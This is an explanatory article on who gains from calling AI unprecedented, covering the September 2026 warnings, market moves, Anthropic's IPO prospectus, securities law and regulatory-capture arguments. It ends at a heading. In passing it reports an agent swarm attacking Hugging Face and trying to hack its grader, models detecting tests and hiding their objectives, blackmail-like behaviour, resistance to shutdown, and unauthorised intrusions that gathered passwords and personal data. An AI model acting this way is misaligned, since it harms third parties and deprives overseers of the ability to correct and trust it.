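# Interested parties and the claim that AI is unprecedented

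## What it means to call AI unprecedented, and who gains by saying so

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do work that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing software, answering questions or planning research. Many people who build, finance, study and regulate these systems call AI unprecedented, meaning that it is so unlike electricity, nuclear power or the internet that their history offers little guidance. Others regard it as one more powerful technology, which will spread, do damage and be regulated much as earlier ones were. Almost all experts on the question also stand to gain or lose by the answer. The companies that understand the newest systems best are selling them, the organisations that study the dangers depend on donors who take those dangers seriously, and well-known doubters have reputations to protect.

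### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He had worked in AI research for about three years, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then for about four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI firms were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips human ability, and "gambling with our lives". The post had passed 150 million views by 10 September, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Coxon also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) printed his words with two replies from colleagues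 who had not resigned.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, replied that he agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, which extends Coxon's horizon from 2030 to about 2036. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that he considered the risk from current systems low. His 10% figure applied to future systems without proper safeguards. The other colleague, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. A Pentagon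 official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, entered the argument on Saturday 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face, a target nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

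1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parts of this would need government help to be legal.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

His rivals agreed with him within hours. Brewster (2026), in *'Dario is right'*, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote that he, too, wanted to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk of xAI, who posted "Dario is right". Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a blog post hostile to the whole effort, adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to the list. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace. None of them proposed to stop.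 In Altman's words, development "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

The response from Washington was hostile. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former "AI czar", told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). On Monday 14 September, Trump declared on Truth Social, "I am the Hoax Buster" (Agence France-Presse, in RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). The same day, he phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, during a live interview and assured an audience of investors and founders over speakerphone that robots would not take over. Basu (*I am the Hoax Buster*, 2026) connected the posts with a view already popular among Trump's Silicon Valley allies, that somebody had manufactured the panic. Sacks attributes it to a well-funded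 "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. He also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", Hallas reported on 16 September (*David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, 2026).

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story dated 27 September, begins by asking what the companies have to gain. The reporter, Garance Burke, found two likely answers: influence before the November midterm elections, and money from both companies' planned stock market listings. Experts and former government evaluators told her the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Amodei returned to the subject in November in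 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation.

### Claims, stakes and hype

These statements mix several kinds of claim that need different evidence. A *capability claim* is about what an AI system can do. Coxon made one when he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models can now detect when someone is testing them. A *risk claim*, such as Hubinger's 10%, is about the harm AI does or may do. A *novelty claim* is that AI differs so much from earlier technologies that their record is a poor guide to it. Coxon came close to one when he wrote, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." That sentence is a risk claim that compares AI with other activities, but anyone who accepts it has a reason to stop treating aircraft, medicines or even nuclear weapons as models for AI.

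A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone may grant that this year's systems break into computers far better than last year's and still think that the history of computer security provides an adequate precedent. Amodei's essay is less sweeping than its reception suggests. He places AI in "a long line of technological miracles" and borrows the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where supervisors sometimes work among a bank's employees. In his account, a technology that helps design its successor has no obvious parallel. The word "unprecedented" can also describe how AI companies behave. VandeHei and Allen called it a gross understatement for the spectacle of fast-growing companies warning that their own products might destroy humanity.

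Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned less than a decade later that people might be unable to stop them, as the Associated Press recalled in ABC7 New York's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Neither man was selling shares in an AI company. Today's companies therefore did not invent the prediction to sell shares, though its age does not show that it is right.

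An *interested party* is someone who gains or loses depending on whether others believe a claim. A *stake* is what that party could gain or lose: money, funding, power or standing. *Hype* is promotion that goes beyond the evidence. Whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence, not on the speaker's stake, so a company may profit from a true claim and a person with nothing to gain may exaggerate.

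People who allege hype often show that someone has a stake in a claim, then speak as if they had shown that the claim is exaggerated. Trent calls existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) Anthropic's marketing department, and points to how closely the resignation, a company report on misuse of Claude and Amodei's essay followed one another. The timing is a fair reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence about whether a swarm of agents could seize the internet within a year. Amodei acknowledges that his company's warnings have drawn accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that should restrain them. The industry's opponents also face the charge that they may repeat its inflated claims in the form of dangers, a habit known as criti-hype.

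### What follows from accepting a novelty claim

People who forecast the effects of a new technology usually begin with old ones. They ask how long earlier inventions took to spread, how often predicted disasters arrived, and which rules worked. The answers give them a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases, which they then adjust for whatever is peculiar to the new case. If AI is unprecedented, there are no similar cases and so no base rate to adjust. That would rule out both the objection that most technological panics came to nothing and the optimistic argument that earlier machines created more jobs than they destroyed.

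Calling AI unprecedented sets aside the historical record, which anybody can consult. Readers then have to rely on theory, direct tests of the systems, or the word of people who have worked with them. In September 2026 the public had mostly the last of these. VandeHei and Allen conceded that the insiders' warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", yet thought it reckless to ignore people who see models before the public does. For anyone worried about vested interests, the most important effect of a novelty claim is that it makes readers more dependent on the testimony of the people with the largest stakes.

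Legal policy depends on the same point. Sacks wants product liability, the ordinary law under which makers pay for the damage their products do, to discipline AI companies, and he opposes requiring government approval of models. His position is sensible if AI is enough like other products for courts to deal with its failures afterwards, but it makes little sense if the first serious failure could be irrecoverable. The European Union has special rules for AI but also treats it partly as an ordinary product, having extended strict product liability to it under rules that apply from 9 December 2026.

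Investors face a version of this problem when they judge estimates of market size. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has spoken of a total addressable market of $30 trillion, meaning all the revenue its kind of product could conceivably earn. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a satirical set of risk factors for an AI company's share offering, gives its imaginary firm a market of up to $126 trillion, which it says equals world economic output. By that figure, Anthropic's estimate is nearly a quarter of world output. Nobody would reach that estimate by studying earlier software companies, so an investor who believes it has already accepted the claim that AI's power is unprecedented.

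Denying that AI is unprecedented does not settle the matter either, because someone must still choose which past cases to compare it with. An interested party can skew that choice as easily as it can refuse any comparison. Trump grouped the fear of AI with the Russia investigation, his impeachments and climate change, all of which he calls hoaxes. Judged by those examples as he sees them, alarms are almost never justified. But scientific evidence supports the warnings about climate change, so at least one of the alarms he dismisses is well founded.

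### Who gains from which answer

"Unprecedented" can refer to AI's power or its danger, and people differ in how much they gain from each claim. Standing to gain from a claim doesn't prove a motive for making it, and parties within the same group differ.

| Party | Gain if AI is unprecedented in power | Gain if AI is unprecedented in danger | Gain if AI is ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs | Higher valuations, more customers, easier recruitment | A name for responsibility; a hand in writing rules that newcomers may struggle to meet | Lighter regulation and familiar legal duties |
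| Chip makers | Orders for ever larger data centres | Little, since a slowdown would cut orders | Freedom from special controls on sales |
| Investors | Rising share prices and lucrative listings | Protection for the established firms they own, if rules keep rivals out | Profit for those who bet against AI shares |
| Safety organisations | Greater urgency for their work | Donations, influence and a formal role inspecting the labs | Almost nothing; their case for funding weakens |
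| Critics of present harms | Some attention, as large systems do large damage | Support for strict rules, but a smaller audience if "danger" means extinction | Attention to surveillance, warfare and data centres |
| Sceptics | Little; their forecasts look wrong | Little, for the same reason | Readers, standing and vindication |
| Politicians | Credit for growth and for leading China | A cause to campaign on and grounds for new powers | A reason to leave the matter alone |

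The labs can gain from both kinds of novelty, as long as the danger seems great enough to require careful developers but not so great that governments ban the product. Anthropic's position makes it easy to understand why people suspect its motives. Karpf, who is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, points out that the company is leading the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares after two profitable quarters in a row. A company in the lead loses less than its rivals when everyone slows down. That explanation fits Amodei better than it fits Altman and Musk, who agreed with him even though their companies are behind. Trump asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies, and took this as a sign of bad faith, though others could take it as a sign of sincerity.

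The people who called the warnings a hoax also have stakes in AI. Trump prefers to see AI as unprecedented in power but ordinary in danger. According to Basu, he counts the stock market, the data centres and the race with China as parts of a boom that belongs to him. Sacks invests in technology companies, and Huang sells the chips the boom runs on. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares there vested, but he still has a financial interest in AI because he owns equity in OpenAI.

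Critics of the harm AI already does object to both camps. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from present risks, such as military systems that already help to kill people. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) makes the same complaint about a debate that offers only apocalypse or redemption while executives grow rich. These critics also gain if readers discount the extinction warnings, because they compete with those warnings for public attention. But their examples are easier to examine than a forecast for 2036.

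### Two questions

A salary or shareholding in an AI company may change what people say about AI, or even what they believe. People who were already convinced of AI's importance may also have gone to work where that conviction pays. Seeing only that someone is well paid and believes in AI's importance, an observer cannot tell whether the pay or the belief came first.

The other question is whether a speaker's stake should count against evidence that anyone can check. In Fight for the Future's *Statement* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, said that people cannot really trust anything the industry's "self-interested billionaires" say, but also urged them to believe that the technology is dangerous. That would be a contradiction if the executives' word were the only evidence. To judge Coxon's report of what senior colleagues fear in private, a reader has little besides his word and theirs.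 The attack on Hugging Face, however, left a victim outside OpenAI, and people can argue about its causes from the facts, including some observers' point that humans had switched off some of the guardrails beforehand.

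## How commercial stakes shape what AI developers claim

Critics who think AI companies profit from alarm usually have one of two mechanisms in mind. One is that claims of danger work as advertising, because people who believe a system could wreck civilisation will also believe it can do office work, and so will buy it, invest in it or go to work for its maker. The other is that claims of danger help justify regulation, which leading companies can afford more easily than newcomers can. Commentators tend to treat the two as one, although the first depends on customers being impressed and still willing to buy, and the second on legislators being alarmed enough to act. An advertising effect should appear in sales and share prices, and a regulatory effect in lobbying and the wording of laws.

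### Danger as advertisement

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that warnings about AI's dangers help to sell it. AI is extremely expensive and its business model is still speculative, so in his account the investment pays off only if people adopt the technology in every part of their working and private lives. They will do that only if they think it is very good, and a machine that could end civilisation sounds extremely capable. Serazio does not accuse anybody of lying. He thinks the risks may be real and that the warnings work as advertising whether or not anyone intends them to.

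The argument has four steps:

1. A developer needs customers, skilled recruits and a great deal of capital.
2. Its executives or staff say that its systems are dangerous, or soon will be.
3. The audience infers that the systems must be extraordinarily able.
4. Customers sign contracts, engineers apply for jobs and investors accept a higher valuation.

The inference in step 3 is the weak point, because something can be dangerous without being capable. Asbestos is dangerous but has no skills, and a chatbot that gives bad medical advice is dangerous because it does its job badly. But the inference works well for the danger that Amodei described in September. A swarm of agents that could seize the internet would have to write software, plan and recover from mistakes, and Anthropic sells those skills. Its founders made the connection in a letter to prospective shareholders, writing that "anything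 so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes the letter and remarks that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is, in some ways, the company's main selling point.

If AI is hazardous, a nervous business also has a reason to buy from the supplier that talks most about safety, and Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts business customers in this way. But a reputation for scruples can lose sales too. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow the military all lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has since warned investors that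 the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

If warnings do work as advertisements, investors should value AI companies more highly when insiders deliver alarming news. Developers should also publicize the danger where buyers will see it, and prefer dangers that make the product look impressive to those that make it look shoddy. Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, in advertisements that offered help with book clubs, children's letters and eulogies. These paid messages are reassuring, although news coverage may spread the warnings at no cost to the companies.

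### The markets on 14 September 2026

The first trading day after Amodei's call for a slower pace was Monday 14 September. In the table below, the figures for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are from mid-morning trading in New York, as reported by Roytburg (2026) in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. The other falls and the gains of the three software companies are closing figures from Choe (2026), *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier*.

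| Company or index | Change | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | −10.7% | Major investor in OpenAI |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | Sells the chips that train AI models |
| Kospi (South Korea) | −3.3% | Dominated by the chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix |
| SpaceX | −2% | Elon Musk's company, which earns part of its income from AI |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | Large American companies of all kinds |
| Amazon | about −1.6% (morning) | Builds and rents out data centres |
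| Meta | about +1.4% (morning) | Builds data centres and its own models |
| Microsoft | +1.6% (morning) | Builds and rents out data centres |
| Alphabet | almost +2% (morning) | Owns Google DeepMind; builds data centres |
| Adobe, Intuit, Autodesk | +5.3%, +5.5%, +7.8% | Software companies that AI might undercut |

Alphabet and Meta probably kept their gains until the close. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that communication services, the S&P 500 sector that includes both companies, closed 2.79% higher, while the technology sector fell 1.67%.

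These movements are hard to reconcile with the idea that a warning of catastrophe is good publicity for the whole industry. Nvidia sells to almost everyone who builds AI, so if the warning had convinced investors that the technology was even more powerful than they thought, they should have wanted more Nvidia shares. The companies whose shares rose did so for a reason unrelated to how powerful AI is. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slows, the big owners of data centres can stop building and collect the returns on what they already have. He compared this with Amazon's decision to stop adding warehouses after the pandemic, which increased its cash flow. Chip makers, however, lose sales when their customers stop building.

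The software companies are the most telling comparison because investors had earlier sold shares in Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe for fear that AI-powered competitors would take their business. News that AI was stronger than expected should have pushed those shares down again, but they rose 5% to 8%, as one would expect if investors gave more weight to "slower" than to "stronger".

One day's trading can't show much more than that, because Amodei had said both that AI was dangerous and that the industry should slow down. A slowdown would cut orders for chips even if the warning about danger impressed everybody. Other news was also moving prices. Oil approached $110 a barrel that morning, the yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that Wednesday. AI shares had already been under pressure because many people thought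 they were too expensive. SoftBank faced a separate problem, because Altman had said that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to sell shares, which postponed a large payday for OpenAI's backers.

Not all investors expected a slowdown. Luria doubted it because no lab had announced a halt to training, and the analyst Dan Ives thought that Meta, software companies and other developers would use any pause to catch up. The largest gap in the evidence is that Anthropic and OpenAI were both private, so they had no share prices to show how the warning affected those who gave it. Shares in Alphabet and SpaceX, whose AI leaders had endorsed the call, moved in opposite directions. The day's trading is evidence against the strong claim that predictions of doom lift AI shares in general, but Anthropic and OpenAI may have gained while their suppliers lost.

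### How Anthropic's own shares fared

Anthropic was considering a share sale well before September. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share offerings. Amodei therefore had an obvious stake in how investors saw the company when he wrote his essay. It is less clear how that stake influenced him, because he proposed limiting how fast the company's product can improve, which a seller who wants a high price would not normally do a few weeks before a sale.

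Journalists saw the warning as both an asset and a liability. City AM presented it as a burden on Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, in the headline *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The article also quotes a letter from the British politician Darren Jones, who described a debate that ranged from fears of "the end of humanity" to charges that the warnings were "marketing hype" before AI companies went public. Jones did not take a side, but wanted a treaty on superintelligence in either case.

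Investors paid $83 a share for Anthropic, above the $70 to $78 it had planned to charge, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, as AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported, up from $965 billion in its last private funding round in May. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than any company had raised in an IPO before, and the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November. For a while the company was worth more than $2 trillion, CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calculated, before the price fell. The shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.

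Ten weeks of headlines about extinction did not stop Anthropic from selling its shares at a very high price. The headlines may have helped, but the growth of the business could explain the price without them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, and called that disappointing by the company's own standards. Sales growth of 45% in three months makes a rise of roughly 55% in the company's value over six months unsurprising. Amodei's video for prospective investors promoted the benefits of AI and presented managing the danger as a condition of getting them. As quoted by Inquisitr, he said that AI could bring "an age of miracles" if the company did things right, and that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully while running a viable business.

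A better test would compare two labs with similar products and growth, only one of which issued warnings, but no such pair is publicly traded.

### Ninety-three pages of risk

An American company must publish a prospectus before it sells shares. This document describes the company's business and lists the "risk factors" that might cost investors their money. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta.

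The comparison with Meta is the most striking but also the least fair, because Meta went public in 2012, as Facebook, and companies have written longer risk sections since. Quantinuum is a better benchmark, and Anthropic's section is about 40% longer than Quantinuum's.

Length aside, some of the contents have no precedent. Anthropic told investors that sufficiently advanced AI, without proper safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Mills thinks no company in modern history has gone to such extremes in a share offering. Anthropic also disclosed that:

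- AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down;
- four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and one of them collected passwords, changed settings and read an individual's personal information;
- its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including research on safety, so misaligned behaviour could undermine that work;
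- its ability to measure whether models pursue the right aims may decline, because they have become better at hiding their objectives;
- the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from one catastrophic accident.

Next to these stand ordinary worries about keeping staff, paying for computing power and depending on a few large customers.

The prospectus also contains a novelty claim in its description of the business. Anthropic wrote that for the first time in history "intelligence is something humans can build", and that AI would transform the economy more than industrialisation, electricity, semiconductors and the internet had. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes both statements, along with the full sentence about existential risk. Together, these passages look like an example of the advertising argument, since they present AI as unprecedented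 in both power and danger.

Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the danger very seriously, read the text and had the opposite complaint. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and how much it would pay for safety. He found that it mentions existential risk briefly, treats aligning its models as a fairly ordinary problem, and generally tries to sound like a normal company. The wording supports him. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" within the company and by outsiders, which would be true even if all the concerns were foolish, and did not say that it believes its products might kill everyone. Nolan recalls that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is far more frightening than what his company told investors. If Anthropic were using danger as a sales pitch, it would probably have stressed it in the document that matters most to buyers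 of its shares.

*Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) compares the company's prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks. Chakravorti compiled the register himself, so he has a stake in finding gaps. Anthropic mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of human abilities that may follow. It does include rogue agents and catastrophic risk. A company that wanted to look powerful would make that selection, so the filing is some evidence of that motive. But Chakravorti also offers a more ordinary explanation, that a prospectus covers harm only as a cost to shareholders. Anthropic's lawyers have no duty to mention a doctor whose skills fade after long use of an algorithm, because the harm falls on her and not on shareholders.

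### What the law rewards

Liability law gives Anthropic reasons to be truthful in a prospectus that don't apply when its executives post on social media. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue the company if its registration statement misstates a material fact or omits one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. If Anthropic had concealed its models' intrusions into other companies' computers, and the share price had collapsed when the news came out, the claims could have been very large.

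The same law encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because leaving out a risk that later materialises can cost billions, far more than paying a lawyer to add a paragraph. When the SEC revised its disclosure rules in 2020, companies and their advisers told it that fear of litigation was making risk sections longer. The SEC cited research by Anne Beatty and colleagues, who found that these sections grew by more than 50% between 2006 and 2014, while the rest of the annual report grew by about 10%. The researchers argued that companies disclosed more risks that were immaterial as the threat of lawsuits increased after the financial crisis. The SEC responded by requiring a summary of at most two pages for any risk section longer than 15 pages, and Anthropic's is about six times that length.

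In February 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, complained that companies still feel compelled to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency to guard against hindsight litigation" (Bloomberg Law, *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures*, 2026). He has also asked what risk factors are for. *SEC Chairman Atkins Talks “Risk Factors” Reform*, an account of his speech by the law firm Cooley, suggests that they either tell investors what seriously worries managers or provide a defence in court. If the second answer is right, a mention of human extinction in a prospectus reflects legal caution more than a judgement about AI.

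Warnings also help protect companies from lawsuits over optimistic forecasts. In American law, a "safe harbor" makes it harder for investors to sue listed companies over forecasts that turn out wrong, but it does not cover initial public offerings. Rose (2022), in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, explains that the resulting liability risk is too great for companies going public to share their managers' projections. These companies can still use a defence created by judges, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which a forecast accompanied by enough specific warnings is less likely to count as misleading. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) advises that private as well as public companies can rely on it. So a company that tells investors AI will matter more than electricity has a legal reason to say in the same document how badly things might go.

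Padding disclosures has limited benefits. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) analysed IPO documents from 1996 to 2015. An extra 10% of generic text was associated with savings of about $65,000 in legal fees, but also with losses of as much as $5 million to $6 million in the price investors paid, and with more lawsuits. Legal pressure can also improve disclosure. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, found that companies facing a higher risk of litigation disclosed more risk factors, revised them more from year to year and wrote them more readably.

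A warning can even create liability. According to *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors*, some American courts have held that a company which says something *may* happen implies that it has not happened yet. This probably explains why Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by ABC News, refers to both past and future when it says that the company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

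That distinction helps anyone trying to learn about AI from such a document. Anthropic's report that four models broke into real systems is a specific statement about the past, which investigators could check and buyers could sue over if it were false. Its report that people are concerned about existential risk would be hard to prove false, and the company risks little by including it. The claim that AI will outdo electricity comes with the words "we believe". Under the Supreme Court's 2015 *Omnicare* decision, a sincerely held opinion in such a document is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong, though a company can still be liable for hiding facts that undercut it.

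Public warnings by executives create legal risk. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic listed its statements about the risks of AI among its risk factors, because they "may be used against us in litigation". A plaintiff injured by one of its models could argue that the company knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. A company that saw its warnings purely as advertising would have to weigh this risk against the benefit.

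### Bootleggers and Baptists

The argument that businesses use danger to justify favourable rules is older than the AI industry. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, then at the US Federal Trade Commission, published an article called "Bootleggers and Baptists" in the magazine *Regulation*. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales that many American towns and states once had. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because it closed their legal competitors for one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a reason they could repeat in public, and the bootleggers had money to spend on the politicians. Yandle argued that regulation lasts when both kinds of supporter want it, and that the two need not conspire.

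The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea of Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed a small group of AI suppliers and protected them from start-ups and from open-source models, which anyone may download and modify. He added that the bootleggers tend to get what they want from such alliances. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, was blunter. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Andreessen, like Sacks, has money at stake, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups that would have to obey the rules or compete with companies that could more easily afford to comply.

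For an AI developer, the steps run as follows:

1. A leading company wants to keep its lead.
2. It warns that AI is dangerous enough to need special rules.
3. Legislators, pressed by people who believe the warning, adopt rules with high fixed costs, such as licences, audits or compulsory testing.
4. The leader can afford them, smaller rivals fall away, and the survivors can charge more.

If Yandle's theory describes the AI industry, we would expect the largest developers to lobby for binding rules, those rules to burden small companies most, and small companies and their investors to oppose them. The theory has no bearing on whether the danger exists, since companies can profit from rules against real or imagined dangers.

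### What the labs did when legislators acted

In May 2023 Altman asked a US Senate committee for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems, a request that closely fits Andreessen's description. OpenAI's later conduct fits it less well, since Altman told another Senate hearing two years later that a system of prior government approval modelled on Europe's would be "disastrous".

The first serious test came in 2024 with California's SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and answer to the state's attorney general if their negligence led to a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out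 of California, and that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Anthropic at first withheld its support and asked for changes, including less state power to punish companies before any harm had occurred. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, accepted many of the changes, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, whose company xAI was then a newcomer, said that California should probably pass it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

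Most of this is evidence against the theory. The richest developers opposed the rule they were supposed to want, as did the investor who had accused them of wanting it, while a newcomer supported it. A defender of the theory can reply that incumbents want rules they wrote themselves, and that OpenAI preferred a federal regime because it expected more influence over one. That may be so, but if both support for a bill and opposition to it are taken as proof of capture, no lobbying record could count against the charge.

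The text of a law shows which companies it burdens. California's next AI safety bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report safety concerns. The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that meet federal or European standards as complying with California's. Technology trade associations opposed the bill, though Meta called it a positive step after it passed.

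When Sacks made his accusation, Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported the revenue threshold in SB 53 to protect start-ups, which are also among its most important customers. This is a good answer to the claim that the law keeps newcomers out, because the main duties apply only to very large companies. But the law could still have given Anthropic an advantage over its large competitors. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so compulsory publication required little extra work from it and more from any large competitor that had been less careful. However, a company that thought such frameworks necessary would also adopt one early and then ask everybody else to do the same.

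### Money in the 2026 elections

Campaign spending shows how much AI companies and their owners will pay to get or prevent regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the founding backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules over differing state laws. It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections in 2026 to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it made the gift because companies building AI have a responsibility to see that it serves the public good.

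These early campaign figures don't include everything the groups went on to spend, but Leading the Future had raised more than six dollars to resist stricter rules for every dollar Anthropic gave to support them. If the industry shared a plan to obtain regulation by frightening the public, most of its political money would not have gone to preventing regulation. Anthropic is the exception, so the charge of regulatory capture has to rest mainly on it.

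The company's proposal of September 2026 supports that charge more strongly than either Californian bill does. A limit on the pace of progress, unlike a duty to publish documents, would restrain companies trying to catch up. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a statement that Anthropic will not slow down alone. In it, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve AI, the process that Amodei gave as his first reason for slowing down. An agreement that slowed every company would let Anthropic slow down and stay in the lead.

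A company that wanted to protect its lead and one that sincerely feared the race would both ask for an agreement to limit AI development, since a company that stopped alone would let a less worried competitor take the lead. The terms a company would accept could help reveal its motive. A company that mainly wanted to protect its position would prefer a limit on how fast each company may improve, which would keep the competitors in their current order. One that mainly feared the technology should also accept a ceiling on capability, which would stop the leader first and let the others catch up.

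## How funding and standing shape the claims of safety advocates and sceptics

Few organisations that warn about AI sell anything, and most are charities funded by donors who share their fears. But exaggerating the danger may still bring them grants, staff and invitations to testify. People who call the danger overblown also stand to gain, whether they have a stake in AI companies or sell books and newsletters to readers tired of hearing about doom.

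### A few large donors

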